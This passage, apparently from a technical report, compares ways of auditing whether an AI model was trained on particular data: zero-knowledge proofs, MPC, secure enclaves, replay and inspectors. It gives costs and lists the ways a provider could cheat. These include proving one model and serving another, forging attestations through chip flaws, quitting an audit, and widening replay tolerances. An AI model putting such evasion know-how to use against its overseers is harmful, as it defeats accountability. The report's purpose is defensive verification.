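The provider could derive the order from a hash of all the commitments instead of from the public random source, much as Choi and colleagues derive the seed. But it could then try many orders by changing its salts.

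#### Rounding inside a proof

The proof system works only with whole numbers, so the provider scales every decimal up, as the parties do in MPC, and scales the products back down. Earlier proof systems rounded down when scaling back down. This does little harm when a trained model classifies a picture, but training changes the weights in tiny steps, and rounding down distorts many of them.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues round to the nearest whole number instead. To prove that b is a divided by c, correctly rounded, the provider shows that some remainder r satisfies

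2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For 18 divided by 5, which is 3.6, the left side is 41 and the right side is 10·4 + 1, so b is 4. A provider that tried b = 3 would need a remainder of 11, which is too large. In tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, rounding down instead of to the nearest number reduced accuracy by up to 11.3 percentage points. With high precision and rounding to the nearest number, the flower classifier got 79.7% of its test pictures right, compared with 80.4% after ordinary training.

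#### What could still go wrong in the cryptography

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues calculate that a run of 1,700 steps on 1,020 pictures needs at most 7,820 hashes, commitments and proofs. A provider could break the chain by forging any one of them. If the chance of forging each is one in 2¹²⁸, the chance of forging at least one is no more than about one in 2¹¹⁵, which is still negligible.

The tested version also relies on public parameters computed from a secret random number, and anyone who knew that number could forge proofs. More than 75 participants generated the parameters jointly, and the secret is safe as long as at least one of them was honest. If critics still objected, a provider could use a variant that needs no secret, though its proofs are larger.

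Anyone with a large enough quantum computer could also forge proofs of this type. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this risk for an audit whose result matters for five to ten years. For longer periods, they suggest hash-based proofs, which are larger and slower to check.

### What it cost in 2024

Proving one gradient step on one image took up to 328 seconds for MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, and 48 seconds at the lowest precision tested. Checking each proof took about 10 milliseconds, and the proof was about 9 kilobytes.

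Waiwitlikhit and colleagues priced several audits at $1.286 an hour for a rented machine:

| Audit | Cost of the proof |
|---|---|
| Does a recommender bury an item? (to within 5 percentage points) | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Does any of 1,020 flower pictures resemble the rightsholder's? | $108 |
| How would a recommender's choices change if its inputs or settings changed? | $8,456 |

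The $108 is roughly equal to the egress fees for each of three MPC servers in a similar pass over the pictures, but this approach doesn't require anyone to trust a server operator. That amount would buy about 84 hours on one machine. It covers only step 5, the comparison of features, and the proof of training costs extra.

That extra cost is less certain, because Waiwitlikhit and colleagues carried out the training in full but only estimated the cost of proving it. Their lowest estimate for a classifier that stays within one percentage point of its ordinary accuracy is $282. A photographer's case with fifty passes over 1,020 pictures could cost more. At 328 seconds per picture in each pass, proving the training would take one machine about 194 days and cost roughly $6,000. The provider knows all the intermediate weights after training, so it could divide the work among a hundred machines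 and finish in two days at the same cost.

The counterfactual audit in the last row of the table is so expensive because it includes two proofs of training. The provider trains the recommender, changes something, retrains it and compares the results.

A small company could afford these sums, and a photographer in a serious dispute probably could too. By the same paper's estimate, training a small image network under MPC would cost $475,234 in bandwidth alone, even with semi-honest parties, compared with $2,417 to prove the training in zero knowledge.

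### What a valid proof leaves open

ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, because the checker has to know which equations the proof is about. Some providers consider the architecture itself a secret. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, August 2026) mentions newer schemes that also hide the structure of image networks. Hiding the structure usually means that proving takes more computation, since many of the known shortcuts exploit it.

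Poisoned data pass too, as they would with any of the other methods.

The protocol also has to begin before training does, because a provider cannot retroactively change an existing model's training to follow an order set by a public random source or to use whole-number arithmetic. For models already on the market, ZkAudit could still prove the result of an audit function on a committed folder, but it could not prove that the model was trained on that folder's contents.

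A provider can prove things about the committed model and run a different one in production, a problem Scaramuzza and colleagues call the deployment integrity gap. They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which software behaved differently under test than on the road. Even an honest provider may have two slightly different models, since it proves results for a version converted to whole numbers and may serve the ordinary one to customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the relative error from this conversion at up to 0.1% with current tools.

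A proof for every answer would show that none came from another model, but proving even a tiny model's answer took Scaramuzza and colleagues about 0.6 seconds, over 100,000 times as long as computing it. The provider could save time by recording all its answers in a chain of hashes and proving only a random sample. With one answer in a thousand sampled, the average time per answer for the same tiny model fell to about 1.5 milliseconds. If the service gave a million answers and a tenth came from another model, a sample of a thousand would almost certainly include some of them. If only a thousand came from another model, the chance would be about 63%. Customers would also have to confirm that the answers they received are in the chain.

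### Proving larger training runs

Training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it repeats the calculation thousands of times and adds a backward pass each time. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) started with logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models. The prover needed about an hour of data-dependent preparation, then just under ten minutes to complete the proof.

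Two later systems moved on to neural networks. The developers of zkDL claimed, in a notice from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2023), that they could prove a training step of a 200-million-parameter network in under a minute. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, whose contribution Allen and colleagues describe as a better way to combine the proofs of many steps, so that a checker need not go through thousands of separate files.

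Liang and colleagues give Kaizen's proving time as 882 seconds per step for VGG-11, an image network with 10.1 million parameters. They took the figure from the Kaizen paper and could not repeat the measurement because there was no public implementation.

zkDL is faster on a network twenty times the size, but speeds like these are hard to compare because the systems prove different operations. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that neither zkDL nor Kaizen implements softmax, the usual last step of a classifier. Both therefore train classifiers with a simpler measure of error than developers normally choose.

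| System | Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | 1,000 | About 70 minutes | 30 seconds | The whole training |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | Up to 328 seconds | 10 milliseconds | One step on one picture |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | 882 seconds | 130 milliseconds | One step |
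| zkLLMPoT | Four language models | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds | Under half a second | One test of the finished model |

At Kaizen's speed, proving the 1,700 steps of the flower classifier would take about 17 days. OPEN-1B, the small language model built for replay, trained for 80,957 steps and has about 160 times as many parameters as VGG-11. If proving time grew in proportion to the parameters, one machine would need more than 350 years to prove its training. The real figure would be higher because each step used millions of tokens.

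Every gradient step repeats the same calculation. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expected a technique called folding to exploit this repetition and cut the computation their method needs by a factor of ten or more. They had not implemented it, and a tenfold cut would still leave 35 years of computation. Allen and colleagues conclude that existing methods for verifying training "lag far behind" what state-of-the-art models would require.

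Data preparation is another obstacle, besides size. Before training starts, a developer collects, cleans and converts the data. Balan and colleagues found in early 2025 that no existing system fully verified this stage, and that none linked proofs all the way from the raw data to an answer.

### Proving a score instead of the training

zkLLMPoT, the system that Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, reaches larger models by leaving the training out. (The name stands for a proof of training, which is misleading.) It proves how well a committed language model does on text that the auditor picks after the commitment.

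Before the provider commits, the auditor chooses what to measure and what range of scores she will accept. The usual measure is the model's error in predicting the next token at each point in a text. She could also compare the model's errors on texts about two groups of people, or test how it responds to dangerous requests.

The provider runs the model on the auditor's text and then proves the score one layer at a time, starting from the last. Sumcheck reduces a claim about a layer's output to one claim about the layer's weights and one about its input. Each layer's input is the previous layer's output, so the provider repeats this until it reaches the text, which the auditor already has. It settles the claims about weights by opening its commitment to the weights at single points. If the provider lied about the score, at least one of these claims would be false.

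For a text of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds on one data-centre GPU for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Softmax took more than half the time in the smaller models. Proofs for the smaller models were 17 to 20 megabytes. Committing to their weights, which the provider has to do only once per model, took another two to three and a half minutes.

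The times are estimates. Liang and colleagues measured the main operations separately on artificial data of the right dimensions and added up the results, so nobody has yet shown a complete proof for a real model at these speeds. They also had the GPU to themselves, and some operations took up to 70 times as long when other people were using it.

Even so, the figures suggest that some audits of language models are now practical. If a novelist wanted to test 50 passages from her books, proving the model's error on all of them would take about 35 to 50 minutes for a model of around a billion parameters, and under two hours for the largest one tested. An accuracy test with 10,000 texts would take five to seven days on one GPU for the smaller models.

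zkLLMPoT does not prove how the provider produced the model's weights. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on biomedical papers cut a model's error on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. A provider could prove a drop of that size, and a customer would know that the model had become better at biomedicine. But the proof would not show whether the provider had trained on licensed or pirated papers.

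The novelist's position is only slightly better. The provider can't hide the model's very small error on her passages, but it can argue that they are easy to predict, or that the model learned them from reviews that quoted her.

Liang and colleagues also assume that the auditor follows the procedure. She learns something about the model from each score, and the protocol doesn't limit how many she may request.

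### Secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof requires the provider to do a lot of extra computation because nobody trusts its computer. Secure hardware is designed to make one part of that computer trustworthy. The processor sets aside an isolated area, often called an enclave, that the machine's owner and operating system are not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it ran there.

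The flower audit could work like this:

1. The provider and the photographer agree on a program that contains the audit function, and each computes its hash.
2. The provider's processor loads the program into the enclave, hashes it and signs the hash with a key that only the processor holds. The manufacturer certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. Each side checks the signature and the hash, then sends its pictures in encrypted form. Only the program in the enclave can decrypt them.
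4. The program checks the provider's pictures against the published commitment and runs the audit function.
5. The processor signs the verdict together with the hash of the program and the commitment. Anyone with the manufacturer's public certificate can check the signature.

The photographer's pictures stay hidden from the provider this time, which a zero-knowledge proof could not offer.

An enclave also makes it simpler to link the folder to the weights. The provider could run its training in the enclave and obtain a signed statement that this data and this code produced these weights. If the provider kept a full training record and used reproducible arithmetic, an enclave could replay the run later without showing anyone the data. This would remove the main objection to replay but would not reduce the computation it requires.

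An enclave can also help with the deployment gap. If the service runs in one, customers can use its attestation to check that the committed model is answering them. Schnabl and colleagues had the same aim for their attestable audits. Scaramuzza and colleagues see proofs and attestation as complementary, with proofs establishing what is true of a model and attestation establishing which model is running.

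#### How much it slows the work

Secure hardware runs ordinary computation in isolation, so the overhead is small. Scaramuzza and colleagues collected published measurements in which running an image network with secure hardware took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long as running it without. They compared these with their own zero-knowledge proofs for much smaller models, which took at least tens of thousands of times as long as the plain calculation.

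The hardware figures, however, come from the first version of Intel's SGX, which could protect only 90 to 256 megabytes of memory at a time. AlexNet, one of the networks tested, did not fit, so part of the measured delay came from moving data in and out of protected memory. Scaramuzza and colleagues say that the second version largely removes this bottleneck, but they had no such machine to test. The figures also do not cover training, which needs more memory and many processors working together. They show that the overhead can be small for a modest network, but are little help in estimating it for a frontier model.

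People already rely on trusted hardware where money is at stake. Allen and colleagues report that software using it builds nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains.

#### Trusting the chip maker

An attestation is only as reliable as the manufacturer that designed the chip and certified its key. The photographer has to trust that the design has no serious flaw, that the manufacturer has not given anyone a spare key, and that the chip in the provider's building works as intended. Neither side chose the manufacturer, and it has little interest in their dispute. Trusting it is therefore better than trusting an auditor proposed by one side, unless the manufacturer is also the provider, its supplier or its investor.

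Researchers have broken the isolation of commercial chips more than once, and in some cases recovered the keys used for attestation. Some attacks exploit errors in the chip's built-in software. Others, called side-channel attacks, infer secrets from physical traces such as timing or power use. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that a single flaw of this kind can let an attacker both read the secrets and falsify the result.

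A stolen attestation key is especially bad for an audit because its holder can put a genuine signature on a statement about a program that never ran, and a court examining the signature would find nothing wrong. A weakness in the mathematics behind a zero-knowledge proof would be just as serious, but finding one would mean breaking methods that any cryptographer can examine, whereas the details of a commercial chip are partly secret.

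The risk also depends on who controls the building where the machine is kept. If the provider does, it has as much time and physical access as it wants and its own secrets are safe, so the photographer bears the risk of a forged verdict. If the photographer's side does, a verdict in her favour might be forged and the provider's pictures might leak. Allen and colleagues therefore consider secure hardware suitable only where the parties are willing to make some assumptions about its operator. A cloud company could keep the machine instead, but it would then be a limited trusted third party, with access to the hardware but not to the files, provided the chip's security works.

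Manufacturers can repair some flaws with updates and revoke the certificates of compromised chips. The photographer should therefore check that the attestation names an up-to-date version of the chip's software and that the certificate is still valid. These checks don't help if a flaw comes to light a year after the audit, because a signature doesn't show whether the chip made it during the audit or a forger made it later and backdated it. Publishing the hash of each attestation on the day of the audit would at least rule out later forgeries.

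## Choosing and combining methods: one audit worked through

A company planning an audit should choose its method late. Scaramuzza and colleagues have the company first decide the purpose of the audit, the stage of the model's life it concerns and the item to examine, such as a dataset or a model. Only then does the company pick a protocol, because the earlier decisions rule some out. When provider and auditor distrust each other, they have five things to decide.

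### Five decisions, in order

The choice of method should start with what the claim is about. If the claim concerns only the finished model's accuracy, replaying the training would expose the training data unnecessarily. The photographer wants to know whether this model learned from her pictures, so she needs evidence linking them to the model's weights. Most methods can establish that link only if the provider prepared for it before training.

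The next question is which secret matters most. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators, like model owners, have secrets, and that the two sides' needs can conflict. The photographer's 50 pictures are probably on her website already, so she loses little by showing them to the provider, and a zero-knowledge proof would suit her. Someone testing a model with confidential questions can't show them to the provider, which leaves MPC, secure hardware or a trusted person.

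The two sides then need to know whom the verdict must convince. If the photographer only wants to decide whether to sue, it needs to convince just her, but a court will want evidence that doesn't depend on her word.

The fourth decision depends on whether anyone can compel the provider to take part, since no technical method works if it declines. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. That seems fair if the provider has agreed to the rules or the law imposes them, but a company may ignore a stranger's request even if it has nothing to hide.

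Budget is the last thing to consider, because even a cheap method wastes money if it doesn't answer the question being audited. A $6,000 proof might suit a hundred photographers acting together, but not a single photographer with a small licence fee at stake.

### The photographer's audit, seven ways

Suppose again that the provider replaced her 12 pictures with pictures of tulips after training and committed to the altered folder. Suppose also that it saved its weights after every step and used reproducible arithmetic.

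In a **full replay**, the photographer receives everything, repeats all 1,700 steps and gets different weights, which reveals the swap. But the provider must give its whole model to someone it is in a dispute with.

**Sampled replay.** Replaying nine random steps would expose the swap with 96% probability. It would not be enough to clear an honest provider, though, because it would show her only about a quarter of the photographs. She would still have to compare her list with the rest, either by seeing the whole folder or by using another method.

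**MPC.** Two parties, or three servers, run the comparison on the folder of tulips. The folder passes, but that result is wrong for the model. Only training under MPC, or separate evidence about the training, would prevent this mistake.

A **third-party inspector** can replay the training run, or find the 12 missing pictures in an old download log. She could use the log even if the provider had kept no training record.

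With a **zero-knowledge proof**, the provider can't produce a valid proof that training on the tulip folder produced this model. An honest provider can prove both the training and the comparison.

A secure hardware enclave replays the training record, finds the mismatch and signs the result. Nobody seems to have published a price for this exact job. Schnabl and colleagues ran safety benchmarks in Amazon's Nitro enclaves at 2.2 times the cost of running them on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times the cost on a GPU. Even at the larger multiple, replaying the training of a classifier this small would probably cost tens of dollars at most.

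The table assumes that the provider prepared for the audit before training and started from random weights.

| Method | Catches a lying provider | Auditor learns only the result | Covers the model in use | Convinces outsiders | Cost for the flowers | What someone must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | Yes | No, she gets the data and weights | Yes, she can compare it with the service | Partly, a judge can rerun a disputed step | Trivial | The auditor not to leak |
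| Sampled replay | Usually, but not if the pictures appeared in few steps | No, she gets weights and some data | Yes, if she gets the final weights | Partly, a judge can rerun a disputed step | Trivial | The auditor not to leak, and the draw to be random |
| MPC, two parties | Only if it lies about the folder after committing | Yes | No | No, unless the parties add a public proof | 10–14 days and $71,000–102,000 each | The cryptography |
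| MPC, three servers | Only if it lies about the folder after committing | Yes | No | No, unless the servers add a public proof | Up to 2 hours and $100–145 per server | No two operators to collude |
| Third-party inspector | Often, even without a training record | No, she sees the files | Yes, on the day she checks | Only those who trust her | One day, or about $75,000 if the provider resists | The inspector |
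| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Yes, apart from the architecture | Only with further proofs of the service's answers | Yes | $108, plus roughly $280–6,000 for the training | The cryptography and its set-up |
| Secure hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the service also runs in it | Yes, while the chip's keys are safe | Probably tens of dollars | The chip maker and whoever holds the machine |

If the provider prepared, the zero-knowledge proof looks best, because neither side has to trust a person or a company and the overhead is tolerable. Secure hardware has less overhead and also hides the photographer's list, so she might reasonably prefer it if she is willing to trust the chip maker. If the provider did not prepare, which is probably true for most models on the market, only the inspector can still say much about the training.

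### The same question for a large language model

Now suppose a novelist asks whether a model learned from her book during training on 10 trillion tokens. She can't use full replay, because only another large developer could afford it. She also can't use either of the MPC methods in the table or a zero-knowledge proof of training. The provider could still prove how large the model's error is on her passages, but that is only indirect evidence about the training.

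Sampled replay is still an option, but a weaker one. Suppose training takes a million steps and her book appears once, in 38 pieces scattered among them. An auditor who replays 1% of the steps has about a 32% chance of replaying one that contains a piece of the book. If the original run cost $100 million, that check costs about $1 million.

Secure hardware remains an option for parts of the audit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports, citing earlier work, that secure computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, and judges it better suited to limited checks on one GPU than to whole frontier training runs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that if verifiable chips are scarce, they could be kept for testing the final model. Searching text is easier because it doesn't need a GPU and the data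 can be split among many enclaves. Such a search could show the novelist whether her book is in the committed dataset, but not whether that dataset is complete.

Of the methods compared, using an inspector remains the most workable. She can search the data in a guarded room, as the newspapers' experts did at OpenAI, or check the list of book collections the provider downloaded, which is far shorter than the text itself.

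### Random replay by an inspector, with a proof for the comparison

Suppose a third-party inspector replays segments of a committed training run, selected by a public random number drawn after the commitment. The photographer sees none of the provider's files, and the provider can't steer the inspector towards clean segments. If the provider disputes a mismatch the inspector reports, the search described by Srivastava and colleagues narrows the dispute to one step, which a judge can rerun. But a false pass triggers no such search, so it may be worth paying a second inspector to draw and replay her own segments.

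This still leaves most of the folder unsearched. For about $108, the provider can prove in zero knowledge that no picture in the folder resembles the photographer's. The replay gives evidence that the folder produced the model. The replay and the proof must refer to the same Merkle root, or the provider could use a different folder for each.

If the photographer wants to hide her list as well, three MPC servers can do the comparison instead. The inspector could run the third server, so the two sides wouldn't need to find another outsider.

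Neither version protects the weights from the inspector, and both can miss an undeclared picture that the provider used in only a few steps. For a large language model, the comparison becomes too big for MPC or a proof, so the inspector would have to run an ordinary search instead.

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tested the data-search part of such an audit with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for working with data users aren't allowed to see. An outside evaluator wanted to search a hidden training set of over 200,000 documents for three biological agents. The evaluator wrote the search program using mock data with the same structure, then submitted it for approval. EleutherAI ran it on the real documents, inspected the results and released a summary.

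The search found 79% of the documents known to be about the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, but only 57% of those known to be about influenza. An auditor who can't see the data may not notice such gaps, so she should test her search on known examples beforehand. EleutherAI also acknowledged that evaluators need assurance that the developer ran the approved program on the promised data. A commitment and a proof would provide that assurance.

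### Replay in a room that both sides control

Governments that wanted to limit AI training by treaty would face the photographer's problem on a much larger scale. For this case, Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world:

1. The provider first hands over only hashes of its training record.
2. Later it brings the record itself into the cluster, which checks it against the hashes.
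3. The cluster replays selected segments.
4. The cluster runs the audit function on the data.
5. Only the verdicts leave the room.

This removes the main objection to replay, because the auditor never holds the data or the weights. The cost of the replay remains, as does the chance that a sample misses a rarely used work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar data centre and warns that preventing leaks could require new hardware or very strict security. The cluster must also reproduce the provider's training closely enough for the comparison to be meaningful.

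Rival states may never agree on a chip that both trust, so Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system meant to work without one. Several different computers repeat the calculation and cross-check the results, while guards and sensors watch the site. The only output released is an answer in a format that both sides agreed on in advance. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks specialists to point out mistakes.

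*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related design, in which a device hashes all traffic entering and leaving the data centre and sends only the hashes to the auditor. An optical splitter gives the provider a copy of the signal sent to the auditor, so the provider can check that nothing else is leaking. The auditor later picks hashes at random and has the provider account for the data behind them inside a secure facility.

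The design mainly targets hidden computing jobs, but it could also help with undeclared training data. Pictures missing from the provider's list would still have passed through the device, unless someone brought them in on a drive or before the device was installed. But random checks would almost certainly miss twelve pictures among billions of records. So far there is a software simulation of part of the device, and its designers say the full set-up still needs testing.

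For a model as small as the flower classifier, a jointly controlled facility could be one new computer in a court's office, bought from a shop that neither side chose. Representatives of both sides would watch it replay the training run and compare the pictures, then copy down the verdict and destroy the disk. This would avoid most of the engineering problems above, though it would still require a usable training record.

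### Secure hardware with inspectors from both sides

A provider can tamper with an enclave in its own building, but Shavit notes that most physical attacks on a chip leave damage that an inspector could find. If inspectors from both sides seal the machine, watch it during the audit and examine it afterwards, physical tampering becomes much riskier.

Inspectors can also help against stolen attestation keys. If they record the identity of the chip in the room before the audit, and the photographer accepts only that chip's signature, a key stolen from another machine is useless to the provider.

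Watching the machine doesn't protect against a flaw in the chip's design or a manufacturer that helps one side. Cankaya considers this disqualifying between hostile states, which are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist governments. A photographer whose opponent is a company can probably accept the risk.

An article in Lawfare argues that all parties can inspect a program down to the last byte, while human inspectors offer no such guarantee. In this combination, the inspectors only guard a machine and don't see the files, so a dishonest inspector has much less to leak.

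### Enclave trials in 2024 and 2026

Secure hardware has got furthest in practice. In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and AISI tried an enclave that was meant to hide a model from its evaluator and the test questions from the model's owner. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the trial used GPT-2, an open-source model, in place of Anthropic's own, and the test had five rows of biology data. Neither side therefore had a real secret at stake.

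On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions from MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions.

The enclave ran on a cloud computer with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The software above the chip's firmware comes from public source code, so anyone can rebuild it and check that its hash matches the signed one. Each side's code runs only after both sides approve it, and the evaluator receives the overall results.

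Some of the code may be secret, which makes it hard to approve. An enclave doesn't automatically stop a program from sending data out, as *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send anything over a network.

They say the protection holds unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. In this test Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chip makers to keep their questions from Google. The test would have been more convincing on a cloud run by someone else. It also covered only the model's behaviour, not what Google had trained the model on.

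*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) is closer to the photographer's needs. It uses secure hardware to issue certificates about confidential datasets and models, which third parties can verify. Such a certificate could show that a committed folder contains no near-copies of her pictures, but she would still need evidence that the folder was the model's training data.

### Warning signs of a failed audit

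An audit can go wrong while every hash and signature is valid. Four things should make an auditor suspicious.

**The provider rewords the claim after the commitment.** After seeing the list, the provider may change "we did not train on these pictures" to "we did not use these pictures in fine-tuning", which can be true even when the first claim is false. The two sides can prevent this by committing to the wording of the claim, the code of the audit function and its threshold on the same day as the data.

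**The audit stops without a good explanation.** MPC lets a party quit when it expects a bad result, and secure hardware doesn't guarantee that a program will finish. In the procedure used for Gemini, whichever side starts the enclave can also switch it off. A stop can also be accidental, but hardware rarely fails. Using Meta's records, Cankaya and colleagues put the rate at about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, hardware failure would stop a two-hour audit on one GPU about once in 25,000 attempts. Software and network faults are more common, so one failure proves little, but a second should count heavily against whoever caused it.

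**Someone widens the tolerance to let a replay pass.** Suppose the agreed limit is 0.01, the replay is off by 0.013, and the provider asks for a limit of 0.02, citing a driver update. The explanation may be true, but accepting 0.02 on request would let the provider set its own limit. The auditor should instead measure the driver's effect on a run that isn't in dispute, set a new limit from that measurement, and draw new segments to replay.

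Cankaya warns that a cheating provider can blame a mismatch on a malfunction, while an auditor who treats every malfunction as cheating will soon wreck the agreement. The two sides should therefore test the system for common false alarms beforehand. They should also agree on how much more the provider must disclose after each unexplained mismatch, until they can attribute it to error or malice.

**The provider may edit the report.** It has a legitimate interest in removing secrets, but it could also use this right to remove the finding. The auditor can publish a salted hash of her full report before showing the report to the provider. If a dispute follows, she can show the original to a judge, who can confirm that she hasn't changed it and compare it with the published version.
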